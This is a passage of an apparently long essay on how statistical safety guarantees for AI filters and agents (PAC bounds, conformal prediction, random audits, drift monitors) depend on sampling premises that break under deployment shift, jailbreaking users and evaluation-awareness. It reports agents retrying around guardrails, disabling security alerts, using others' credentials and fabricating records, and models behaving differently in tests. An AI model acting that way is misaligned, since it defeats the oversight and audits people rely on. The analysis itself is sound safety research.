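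> For every D: if S is an i.i.d. sample from D, then err(h_S, D) ≤ 0.01 with probability at least 0.95.

Now let D′ be the distribution of requests after release. We may put D′ in place of D, but we have to do it everywhere:

> If S is an i.i.d. sample from D′, then err(h_S, D′) ≤ 0.01 with probability at least 0.95.

This is true, but it describes a filter built from the traffic after release, and the developer's filter comes from an earlier sample. A tailor who can fit every customer still has to measure each one, and it doesn't follow that a suit already on the rack will fit the next person through the door. To reach step 3, the developer needs another premise:

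> The sample that produced the filter was an i.i.d. sample from the distribution of the requests that users send after release.

Conformal prediction rests on the premise that each new request is exchangeable with the calibration requests. A developer who can't defend either premise may be able to defend a budget instead, but the budget needs separate evidence.

Step 2 can also fail, because the theorem concerns a distribution fixed before anyone draws the sample. If attackers study the filter and then decide what to send, D′ depends on S.

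### "Guarantees" in a 2015 discussion

An early example is *MIRI's Approach*, which Nate Soares posted in July 2015 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members discuss the risks of advanced AI. Soares wrote it to explain the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make smarter-than-human AI beneficial. He argued that tests alone would not give enough confidence in such a system, and that its designers would also have to understand how it searches for solutions.

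The commenter jacob_cannell asked why developers couldn't test for safety much earlier, on a population of a hundred childlike AIs, and keep propagating the safest designs. Another commenter, whom others in the thread call eli_sennesh, replied that this would require safety guarantees that stay strong as a system gets more resources. When jacob_cannell objected that safety isn't all-or-nothing, eli_sennesh explained that "guarantees" meant "PAC-style guarantees", for which the developer picks ε and δ and then works out how much data the learner needs.

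The word changes meaning within a few comments. eli_sennesh first asked for a guarantee that would hold even after a large change in what the system can do, and therefore in the situations it encounters. A PAC guarantee covers only situations drawn from the same distribution as the sample, a condition the comment does not mention.

Another participant thought eli_sennesh was "overhyping the PAC model" because it deals only with supervised learning, makes simple finite automata unlearnable although people pick them up easily, and ignores the temporal side of learning. They added that nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could learn DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) "under the distribution free assumption". These objections are reasonable, but the participant did not point out that the deployed system may meet cases from a different distribution. eli_sennesh agreed that PAC-style bounds for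 more complicated settings were an open research problem.

Soares's post does mention "independent and identically distributed", as an example of an assumption that researchers could not formulate without probability theory. The post also contains a good example of what can happen when that assumption fails. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The circuit it found used tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested it 3,000 times in that laboratory without a failure, the usual bound, an error rate of at most 0.1 per cent, would have been correct there but would not have applied in a room without the computer.

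Further down the thread, the commenter Manfred came closest to stating the missing premise. An AI that still depends on its makers has a reason to behave well whatever its goals, so good behaviour is only weak evidence of how it will act later. Manfred wrote that further trials "are not independent and so don't accumulate well". This was a reply to jacob_cannell's proposal to test early. The point applies equally to the PAC guarantee, but nobody in the thread applied it there.

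A forum comment should not be judged as a finished safety argument. The commenter claimed that such bounds should be achievable "given the right way of modelling", which leaves room for a better theorem than the standard one. But the participants knew the theory well enough to discuss which classes of rules are learnable, and none of them pointed out the gap.

### Misreadings in medical papers

Jessica Hullman's 2024 statistics blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, lists four misconceptions from papers that apply conformal prediction in health care.

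The conformal score measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. Some authors describe it instead as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as if it could detect a change of distribution. Suppose a request for a poison reaches the ten-category filter in a form new to the model, and the model assigns a probability of 99 per cent to "cookery". The score for "cookery" is then 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is very ordinary. The prediction set contains "cookery" and leaves out the correct category, and the scores give no sign that the request was unusual.

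Other authors know that the coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability and cite methods that relax that assumption, but they write as if those methods needed no additional assumptions. Hullman calls this the belief in "knowledge-free" robustness to distribution shift. Even the method she considers least demanding requires the user to choose a class of functions that covers the relevant shifts. If a hospital chooses a class that doesn't cover the shift it encounters, it has no guarantee under that shift.

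Hullman concludes that there is no knowledge-free way around a violation of the usual assumptions. This is right about the chance that the next patient's prediction set contains the correct diagnosis, but too strong about how often the sets contain it over the long run, which adaptive conformal inference controls on every sequence of cases. However, that method needs feedback after each case, and in a hospital the correct diagnosis may arrive months later or not at all.

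A third misconception is that the guarantee applies to each individual. A commentary in *Nature Medicine* rightly criticises standard AI systems for optimising accuracy over a population when each patient is unique. It then recommends conformal prediction to produce "personalized measures of uncertainty". But the basic guarantee of conformal prediction is also an average over a population, so it does not solve that problem.

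Hullman's fourth item warns critics against treating the simplest version of conformal prediction as the only one. Some papers reject the method for medical use because its coverage fails under shift or in subgroups, but other versions give coverage for each class or for chosen groups, or under stated kinds of shift. One reader of the post, who works with health insurance claims, reported good coverage over long periods and was surprised that Covid had not reduced it. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates that the error rate may still be low when the exchangeability premise fails, even though the theorem no longer supports the bound.

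The list is informal, and Hullman gives no counts. It establishes that researchers make these mistakes, but not how often.

### The same words for two different theorems

Careful authors can also mislead readers because the two senses share a vocabulary. In their widely used tutorial, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) write that conformal prediction's guarantees hold "even without distributional assumptions or model assumptions". Bian and Barber describe their field as valid prediction "without any assumptions on the distribution of the data". In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) write that a system's rate of harmful outcomes converges to a chosen target "without distributional assumptions".

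The first two phrases describe guarantees in the first sense, and they are true if "distribution" means D, the distribution of a single case. But the guarantees also assume exchangeability, which is an assumption about the joint distribution of the whole sequence of cases. A specialist who reads "no assumptions on the distribution" thinks of D, while a newcomer may think of the whole process that produces the data.

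Overman and Bayati do mean the whole process. In their method, weaker overseers score the actions an AI agent is considering, and a number λ sets how much their concern counts against the agent's own preferences. After each action, the method adjusts λ much as adaptive conformal inference adjusts its working value, so the agent becomes more cautious when losses are above the target rate and less cautious when they are below it. The proof is of the same kind and covers sequences that an adversary chooses. But it needs a different assumption, which they call *eventual safety*, that the average loss must become small within a fixed number of steps if λ stays high enough.

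The two kinds of theorem give different guarantees against an opponent who chooses each case after seeing everything that has happened so far. Ordinary conformal prediction can then miss every time, but the bound on the long-run loss still holds.

In a short paragraph on earlier work, Overman and Bayati call conformal prediction "distribution-free" and say that the decision theory behind their own method works "without distributional assumptions". Each description follows the usage of its own literature, but anyone who takes them as synonyms will believe that conformal prediction also withstands an adversary.

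### Where five papers from 2026 state the condition

Four other papers from 2026 offer first-sense guarantees for language models. They differ in how soon a reader finds out about the sampling condition.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) presents a method that checks a model's answer claim by claim as the model writes it. A second model, the guardrail, rates the risk of each claim, and the system rewrites any claim whose risk is too high. A statistical bound then limits the risk of the finished answers, as rated by the same guardrail. The abstract opens with the problem of people jailbreaking language models and calls rigorous guarantees crucial for "universal deployment of LLMs and certifiable compliance with regulatory standards". The introduction refers to "mild assumptions". The main theorem states no condition on where the prompts come from, and the paper mentions exchangeability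 when discussing related work.

The bound uses the average risk on a calibration set, so it is guaranteed only if future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Someone who invents a new jailbreak is trying to send a prompt unlike those. The work is motivated by adversaries who choose their inputs, but its theorem assumes random draws from a fixed source.

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies signals that predict whether a model's written reasoning has led to a correct answer. It aims to set a cut-off on the signal so that few of the accepted answers are wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) does something similar for tasks such as extracting names from a text. Neither abstract mentions exchangeability or i.i.d. data, but both report that their guarantees fail on new data, a warning that may be more useful to an outsider than the technical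 term.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) states the condition most plainly. It studies agents that act through structured commands, such as a payment with an amount and an account number, where hidden text in an email may change the account. The abstract limits the formal guarantees to cases "under exchangeability or after recalibration", and the introduction reserves the word "certificate" for those cases. When the data have shifted but the cut-offs have not been recalibrated, the paper reports only how often the method stayed within its risk budget in the experiments. It also notes that several fields from one episode may be correlated, in which case the calibration set contains less information than its size suggests.

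| Paper | Wording in the abstract | Sampling condition in the abstract | Where else the condition appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | "rigorous safety guarantees" | None | Exchangeability in the discussion of related work |
| Balaji | "distribution-free selective guarantees" | None, but a warning about new benchmarks | Exchangeability in the introduction, i.i.d. data in the validity theorem |
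| Kotte | "distribution-free tools" | None, but a report of failures on new datasets | I.i.d. calibration data, next to the guarantee |
| Rahman and colleagues | "formal per-role guarantees" | Exchangeability or recalibration | Introduction and method |
| Overman and Bayati | "no distributional assumptions" | None needed | The method needs eventual safety instead |

Five papers are far too few to estimate how common these habits are, but they show that an abstract's wording is a poor guide to the theorem. "No distributional assumptions" is accurate in the strong sense, while the "rigorous safety guarantees" depend on a condition that the abstract leaves out.

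Summaries of the methods can also omit the condition. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a long survey for researchers, practitioners and policymakers. In the part on distribution-free methods, they observe that medicine, law and finance may need a high-probability upper bound on "the error rate at test time". They describe conformal prediction and its relatives as ways to get one, without mentioning i.i.d. or exchangeable data. They later hope for new ways to "control uncertainty in the wild, ideally with rigorous statistical methods" of this family. The next chapter begins by explaining that distribution shift occurs when the i.i.d. assumption fails between training and test. A policymaker would have to combine the two chapters to learn that the upper bound may not hold in the wild.

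*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) has an even shorter summary. One sentence of its introduction attributes "distribution-free guarantees on error rates" to conformal prediction without stating the condition they require. Specialists know the condition, but someone who copies the sentence into a report for a regulator may not know that there is one.

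### How the premise drops out

The confusion arises partly because two literatures use "distribution-free" to rule out different assumptions. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) calls conformal prediction the only framework that deserves the title "distribution-free" and explains that it needs no parametric assumptions. This follows the usage of statisticians in the 1950s, who wanted to avoid assuming a normal distribution. In work on arbitrary sequences, such as the decision theory that Overman and Bayati use, the term rules out any assumption about how the data arise. The claim that conformal prediction is the "only" such framework would puzzle a reader used to this meaning, though it makes sense in the statisticians' usage.

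People may also hear "any distribution" as "any situation", because we naturally think of a distribution as a circumstance, such as the patients of one hospital or the customers of one bank. If a bound holds for every hospital, each hospital can get a valid bound by collecting its own sample, but readers may wrongly conclude that one hospital's bound will still hold when the system moves to another. The phrase "universal deployment" in the abstract by Kang and colleagues can give the same impression, but a certificate for one stream of prompts has to be recomputed for the next.

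"Worst case" is ambiguous in the same way. Kotte explains that Hoeffding's standard bound treats the loss as "worst-case on [0,1]". This means the worst distribution of losses between 0 and 1, with the losses still drawn i.i.d. from it. Overman and Bayati use "worst-case risk control" to refer to the worst sequence an adversary can produce. A filter can meet a 1 per cent bound for the worst distribution and still fail every time on the worst request, which an attacker may choose after the filter is released.

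Ordinary experiments rarely reveal the missing premise, that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, because the usual random split makes it true. Balaji randomly splits a set of school mathematics problems into 30 per cent for training, 40 per cent for calibration and 30 per cent for testing. Each run uses only one piece of reasoning per problem, because several pieces about the same problem are dependent. This design makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable. If the observed error rate agrees with the bound, this confirms that the mathematics and the code are right, but not that the bound will still hold if users send something entirely different after release.

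Balaji then applied the same cut-offs to other benchmarks. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations of model, signal and benchmark where the new task was harder than the old one, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. Kotte moved cut-offs from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's ordinary error rate on the new data was already above the target, and the accepted answers missed the target in 14 of them. These tests are deliberately difficult, and an everyday change in traffic might do less harm. But testing on a random split of the original data would not have revealed any of these failures.

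### Averages that sound like promises

A bound on an average is also easy to mistake for a promise about one answer, or about everything a system does in a long task. The PAC-style guarantee in the LessWrong thread allows the system to be wrong a small fraction of the time. A year later, in a research agenda for MIRI, Taylor and colleagues (2016) sought much stronger guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", on the grounds that in some systems a single small mistake can be catastrophic.

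Suppose an agent has an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step, and a task takes 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing a task without any error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the errors cluster, 999 tasks in 1,000 could be perfect and the other could go wrong at every step. The per-step guarantee is the same in both cases, so to get a guarantee about whole tasks, the developer has to sample whole tasks and count the ones that contain an error.

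Taylor and colleagues cite the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework as a precedent for their stronger demand. With high probability, a KWIK learner must be accurate every time it gives an answer during the whole run, not just on average, and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. The inputs may arrive in any order, so they need not come from a shared distribution, but the framework still assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class.

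The notation in a theorem can encourage the same misreading. The main theorem of Kang and colleagues has the form

> Pr[risk of the answer to prompt x ≤ r] ≥ 1 − δ,

where they calculate r from the average risk on the calibration set. It looks like a statement about a single answer. Suppose 10 per cent of the answers have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. With 10,000 calibration prompts and δ = 0.05, r comes out at just under 11 per cent. A random answer has a risk below r with probability 90 per cent, not 95. The formula is a sound bound on the average risk over prompts, and the surrounding text can be read that way, but the displayed line suggests something stronger and false.

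A low average violation rate across many kinds of case can hide a high rate in the dangerous kind. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, fields that determine where an action goes, such as the recipient of a payment, make up about 12 per cent of all fields. An overall limit of 1 per cent on violations therefore permits violations in about 8 per cent of those fields. In one benchmark, a method with an overall limit of 10 per cent had a violation rate of only 2.9 per cent but let through every attack on those fields. Rahman and colleagues address this by setting a separate limit for each kind of field, but they still describe the result as a rate over many fields, not as a certificate for any particular command.

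Even the confidence level is a kind of average. A 90 per cent guarantee means that the procedure issues a bad certificate on at most 10 per cent of all calibration sets, including those on which it issues none. Balaji points out that if the procedure issues a certificate only 10 per cent of the time, every certificate could be wrong. In one of Balaji's simulations, it issued a certificate on 0.4 per cent of calibration sets, and 69 per cent of those certificates were wrong. Most of the failures were small, with error rates typically 4 to 12 per cent above the target in relative terms, but an operator who sees only the issued certificates would not know that they fail so often.

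### Does everyone know about exchangeability?

Specialists have a reasonable defence of the loose wording. Exchangeability is part of the definition of conformal prediction, just as i.i.d. sampling is part of the definition of PAC learning, so an author may leave it out of an abstract because specialists already know it. The people who use the loose wording plainly know the condition. Anastasios Angelopoulos co-wrote both the tutorial that describes the method as valid "even without distributional assumptions" and the textbook with the more careful phrase "minimal assumptions on the distribution of the data". The tutorial's abstract also lists distribution shift among the topics that need an extension of the basic method, so an attentive reader can infer that the basic method doesn't cover it.

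This works as long as the readers are specialists. Even so, some of the researchers on Hullman's list misdescribe what the method guarantees, although they publish research that uses it. Dozens of machine-learning researchers wrote the survey by Yang and colleagues. They clearly know what i.i.d. means, because they use it to define distribution shift, but they didn't repeat the condition in the chapter where they recommend the bounds. Their intended readers include policymakers, who are much less likely to supply it themselves.

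Kang and colleagues' abstract is a harder test because it mentions compliance with regulation. A regulator who read that people jailbreak language models, that existing defences lack guarantees and that a new method provides one could naturally conclude that the guarantee covers jailbreaks. To see the mistake, the regulator would already have to know that a conformal bound assumes exchangeable prompts, and realise that jailbreakers' prompts aren't exchangeable. This danger is plausible, but none of these works reports a regulator or company approving a system because of it.

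The convention is becoming less reliable for specialists too. Under it, they read "without distributional assumptions" as "i.i.d. or exchangeable, with any D". That reading is correct for the tutorial but wrong for Overman and Bayati's paper, where it would lead them to underestimate the theorem. Unless an author puts the theorem's conditions next to the claim, as Rahman and colleagues did in five words, readers have to look them up to find out which sense the author intends.

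## Does deployment satisfy the i.i.d. premise, and can it be made to?

A first-sense guarantee requires the test cases and the deployment cases to be i.i.d., or at least exchangeable. For chatbots and agents, they usually aren't. But a developer can take a random sample of the deployment cases, and the random sampling makes that sample exchangeable with the rest.

### Users who search for failures

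People who want a chatbot to break its rules try a prompt, read the reply and adjust the prompt until it works. Each request therefore depends on earlier replies and is not random. People also reuse the prompts that work, which are called *jailbreaks*.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It found every model vulnerable and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts. A user whose attempts each succeeded independently at that rate would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The same models could still have a very low error rate on ordinary traffic, where few people are trying to break the safeguards.

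The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time testers needed to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that gets round a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes for one generation of models to several hours for a later one. That is a roughly 40-fold improvement, though the testers could still bypass every system in some way. The figure measures only how long it takes to find the first jailbreak. Once someone publishes it, other users need only paste it, so its share of the traffic can rise from nothing to a large fraction within a day.

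Attack success rates also vary greatly between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the security company Gray Swan's results for prompts containing instructions designed to change a model's behaviour. The attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even the 2.3 per cent is an average over one collection of attacks, and an attacker who learns which ones worked will send only those.

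### Agents that change what they see next

An agent's actions affect the situations it meets later, so a change to the system can change its inputs. In *What Can Be Enforced*, Ray (2026) studies this problem for *guardrails*, programs that check each action an agent proposes and block those that break a rule. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments.

Suppose the developer records the assistant working without a guardrail, collects the forbidden payments it proposes, and finds that the guardrail would have blocked 95 per cent of them. With the guardrail switched on, the assistant encounters refusals, which never occurred in the recordings. After a refusal, it may try a smaller amount or a different description. If it makes up to ten attempts, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, a forbidden payment succeeds about 40 per cent of the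 time, compared with 5 per cent if it gives up after the first refusal.

Both assistants could have produced the same recordings, so more recordings of this kind would not help. Ray proves this more generally: when blocking changes what an agent proposes next, neither scores on fixed cases nor runs without the guardrail necessarily determine how well the guardrail works in use. The developer has to model how the agent reacts to a refusal or test the agent with the guardrail on. Ray also gives a conformal certificate, but it assumes that forbidden proposals in the calibration set are exchangeable with those in deployment, and a guardrail that blocks everything can satisfy it.

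Agents can also change the records that developers sample from. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. If nobody notices, later logs contain fewer alerts no matter how the agent behaves.

Some situations arise only after an agent has worked for a long time. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review before giving its Mythos Preview model wider access to internal systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use, and that long runs on a network were hard to test in a short time.

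### Steps that fail together

The steps of one task share a user and a goal, and the same mistake often affects several of them. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) examines systems that defend computer networks in stages. One stage classifies traffic as normal or as a kind of attack, and the next identifies the attacker's technique. If the first stage labels an attack as normal, the second can't identify the technique.

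If each of three stages has a conformal guarantee with a target miss rate of 10 per cent, up to 30 per cent of tasks could contain a miss. Setting the target at 3.3 per cent per stage lowers that limit to 10 per cent, however the stages depend on each other, but the prediction sets get larger and people have to examine more cases.

Li tested two-stage systems with six open language models and two datasets. Failures at the two stages had an average correlation of 0.30, mainly because some traffic was hard to classify at both stages. This dependence reduces the number of failed tasks. If each stage misses 5 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of tasks contain a miss when the misses never coincide, but only 5 per cent do when they always coincide.

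The same dependence is harmful in backup systems. If two filters each miss 1 per cent of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, only 0.01 per cent get past both. If both filters miss the same requests, 1 per cent get past, the same as with one filter.

Dependence also reduces the evidence a test provides, as it did when the developer reworded the same 30 requests. If an agent completes 100 independent tasks of 30 steps each without an error, the developer has 100 tests, not 3,000, and can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most 3 per cent of tasks contain an error.

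### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is in a test, for example because the data look synthetic or an obstacle seems designed to provoke a certain behaviour. OpenAI reports that models get better at this as they become more capable, so a later model may detect a test that an earlier one did not.

Suspecting a test need not change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares the behaviour of six models in tests and in use. The test checks whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect one. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the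 differences as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they suspected a test. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved the rate substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample, but the experiment is still good evidence that a model's guess about a test's purpose can change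 its score.

These figures give a rough measure of how far the tests were from real use. For each of the six models, the share of cases in which it mentioned an evaluation differed between the two by at least 57.0 − 23.5 = 33.5 percentage points. The total variation distance between the test cases and the real ones was therefore at least 0.335, and a distance that large would allow an error rate of 0.1 per cent in the tests to become 33.6 per cent in use. The actual difference happened to go the other way, but Hsu and Arnesen could find that out only by looking at real use.

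OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by taking real conversations, removing identifying details and letting different models continue them. For agents, a separate language model imitates the responses of the software tools, but inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal to the agent that it is being tested. The warnings test remained useful for comparing models, since those that scored better on it also tended to do better in deployment, but its scores were not estimates of the error rate there.

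### Random checks of real decisions

In 2020 two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, debated whether i.i.d. data were the right thing to ask for. Hubinger argued that nobody really has i.i.d. data, if only because training and deployment use different cases. He said developers should instead aim for "verifiability", the ability to check a model's answers at random while it is in use. Shah asked how this differed from an ordinary validation set. He argued that someone who randomly chooses which deployment cases to check is creating i.i.d. samples and applying the i.i.d. theorem to the unchecked cases.

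They agreed on most practical points. The guarantee can hold even if the training data don't resemble the deployment cases. Such resemblance helps the model perform well, but safety depends on how closely the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones. They also agreed that checking fails if the model can predict which answers people will check, although Hubinger did not expect true randomness to be hard to obtain. Hubinger accepted that this would still be an average-case guarantee.

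Shah still opposed a new term for what looked like ordinary sampling. Hubinger thought verifiability could apply more widely, because a checker might accept a convincing justification from the model in place of the correct answer. Shah replied that this seems to assume that whatever convinces a person is true. Hubinger shared the concern, but noted that other proposals, such as debate between AI systems before a human judge, rely on a very similar assumption.

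Shah is right about the mathematics of random checks. Cases drawn from a finite log are only exchangeable, not i.i.d., but exchangeability is enough. Whether a convincing justification is as good as the correct answer cannot be settled by sampling theory, so the following example assumes that the checkers know the correct answers.

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions in a month. At the end of the month the developer picks 3,000 of them at random, and experts find no failures among them. If there were K failures in the whole month, each had a 97 per cent chance of staying out of the sample, so

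> Pr[no failures in the sample] ≈ 0.97^K.

For K = 99, this is 4.9 per cent. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent failed at most 98 times that month.

The guarantee holds however the requests arose, even if attackers wrote all of them and every failure happened within the same hour. The decisions are already a fixed list when the developer draws 3,000 of them, so the only randomness is in the draw. The zero-failure bound for 3,000 i.i.d. tests gives nearly the same figure, about 100 failures in 100,000, but it assumes the randomness that the developer supplies here by sampling.

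The developer can also check decisions during the month, drawing a random number after each one to select it with probability 3 per cent. An attacker who sees the results of all earlier checks gains no advantage, because each new failure still has a 3 per cent chance of being selected. The probability that 99 or more failures occur and the checks find none of them is at most 0.97⁹⁹, again 4.9 per cent. This bound holds for every sequence of requests, as in the second sense of "distribution-free", and the probability comes entirely from the developer's random numbers.

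### What a clean audit can miss

The figure of 98 holds only if the experts recognise every failure they see. If they have a 50 per cent chance of recognising each one, independently of the others, a failure has a 1.5 per cent chance of being discovered, and the limit rises to about 198. The audit puts no limit on any kind of failure that they never recognise.

The system must also be unable to tell which decisions the experts will check. The simplest way to ensure this is to select them after the system has acted, when it can no longer change its behavior. This is a large advantage over an artificial test, where clues in the environment can reveal that the system is being tested. The developer also needs a complete log that the system cannot edit, because decisions missing from the log cannot be sampled.

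The audit bounds the number of failures, but not the harm they do. If only 100 of the 100,000 requests to the chatbot's filter are dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three of them. Even if the filter handles those three correctly, it may have let through the other 97. Ruling out ten or more failures with 95 per cent confidence takes nearly 26,000 checks, and ruling out even one takes 95,000. If the developer can recognise high-stakes decisions in advance, such as large payments, it is better to check all of those and sample the rest.

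Audit results arrive after the decisions have taken effect, which is too late if an error is irreversible. They also apply only to the period that was sampled. In the 2020 debate, Shah imagined a model that predicts COVID cases sensibly until someone factors RSA-2048, a number chosen because it is extremely hard to factor, and then gives a disastrous answer. Such a model would pass every audit until then. An audit of the following month could catch the failure, but only after it had begun.

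### Tests that watch for a change

Between audits, a developer can test whether new requests still look exchangeable with earlier ones. One family of tests works like a series of bets and is built from *e-values*. Vovk describes an e-value as a number computed from the data whose average is at most 1 under every exchangeable distribution. An e-value of 100 is strong evidence against exchangeability, because if the data were exchangeable, the chance of a value that large would be at most 1 in 100.

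For the filter, the developer could give each request a score that measures how unsure the model is about it. If the requests are exchangeable and there are no ties, a new score falls among the highest tenth of all scores so far about one time in ten, whatever the earlier ranks were. The monitor starts with a balance of 1. It doubles the balance after a score in the highest tenth, and otherwise reduces it by a ninth. The average factor is

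> 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · (8/9) = 1,

so the balance does not grow on average while the requests are exchangeable, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent.

This simple version is slow to detect a late change. The balance typically shrinks by about 3.6 per cent with each normal request, so after 10,000 of them it is practically zero. If half of all requests then begin to score in the highest tenth, the monitor takes about 1,300 more requests to recover and raise an alarm.

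A better version resets the balance to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This removes the guarantee that there will probably never be a false alarm, but if the alarm is raised at a balance of 10,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 requests. After the same change, the balance typically grows by a third per request, so the alarm comes after about 32 requests. If the share of high scores rises only from 10 to 20 per cent, the alarm comes after about 210.

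No test of this kind can warn of a change before it happens. Until the first unusual request arrives, the data look the same whether or not a change is coming, so a rule that raised the alarm in advance would raise it just as often when nothing was coming. One unusual request is not enough to raise the alarm, since it can at most double the balance. The filter will have screened dozens of requests from the new traffic before the alarm is raised.

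The monitor also misses changes that do not affect its scores, such as new requests for poison that the model confidently classifies as cooking. If a gradual change goes undetected for long enough, the unusual scores become part of the comparison group and no longer stand out.

A broken premise is sometimes much easier to see. Li took classifiers calibrated on one set of network data and applied them to another. In all 12 combinations tested, the prediction sets missed the correct category every time, although the model's first choice was still correct in up to 78 per cent of cases. The sets missed because 96 to 100 per cent of them were empty. No category had a score below the cut-off from the original calibration. An operator can notice empty sets without knowing the correct categories.

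### What safety cases use in place of the premise

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI and asks developers to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period, the deployment window, is below a threshold such as 0.1 per cent.

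Random tests alone could hardly establish this. If the system answers a million requests in that period and a single bad answer could cause a catastrophe, the failure rate has to be around one in a billion. Showing that at 95 per cent confidence takes about three billion i.i.d. tests without a failure.

Clymer and colleagues make the premise an explicit part of the argument. One of their six steps is to justify the assumptions about deployment, such as the assumption that companies allowed to modify a model will follow the terms of service. They warn that good behaviour in tests may not continue, because of distribution shift and very rare inputs that the tests never sampled. Their example of a shift is that users may together put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did.

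Clymer and colleagues propose a different argument for systems that are safe only because of restrictions around them. It assumes that some users and models will pursue the best strategy available to them, and testers try to show that even those strategies fail. The tests no longer need to resemble ordinary traffic, but the testers must be nearly as good at finding strategies as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that auditors keep monitoring whether a safety case still holds, and that regulators reassess the system before extending the deployment window.

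Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, are more sceptical of testing. They observe that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. In their example of a statistical argument, a self-driving car completes a million miles without the test driver having to intervene, and they conclude that its failure rate in the same conditions is "probably" below one in a million miles. That "probably" is weak, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of completing the million miles without a failure. Claiming the same bound with 95 per cent confidence would take three million miles without a failure.

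They add that even this inference may stop being valid if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and drive more aggressively around them. Because powerful AI is likely to create new situations, they advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur. They would replace the i.i.d. premise with a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, and prove that the system meets a safety specification within that model. The proof can cover all inputs, so the tests no longer need to match deployment, but the world model must include every future effect that matters for safety.

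Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more recent and has a similar structure. It divides the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Part of the support for that claim is experience with earlier models, which is useful only if the new ones are similar enough. The limitations Anthropic lists include that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than expected. Either would make behaviour in tests a poor guide to behaviour in use.

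OpenAI plans to make searches by AI agents a core source of evidence for its safety cases. These agents change a task, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. Such a search can prove that a failure exists, but it does not give a failure rate because it does not sample cases at random. If it finds no failures, a better search might still find some.

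The Institute for Security and Technology concludes from the Mythos Preview case that testing before release is necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It recommends releasing systems in stages, observing them in use and renewing their authorisation repeatedly. This makes statistical sense, because only cases from deployment can show what deployment is like. But each stage has to be small enough that its failures are tolerable.

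### Rewriting a vague claim

Consider the claim "Our filter has a distribution-free guarantee of 99.9 per cent reliability." It does not say which requests it covers or what counts as a failure. After a random audit, the developer could write this:

> In November, the chatbot received 100,000 requests in English from business customers, and we did not change the filter. In December, we drew 3,000 of these requests at random. Reviewers judged 60 of them dangerous. The filter flagged all 60 and every version of them with up to two letters changed. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 4.9 per cent of November's dangerous requests could have passed the filter, as sent or with up to two letters changed.

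The task distribution is now defined by random draws from the dangerous requests in one month's log. The permitted perturbations are up to two letter changes per request. The error measure is the share of dangerous requests for which the filter passes at least one permitted version. The claim also includes a confidence level and a time period.

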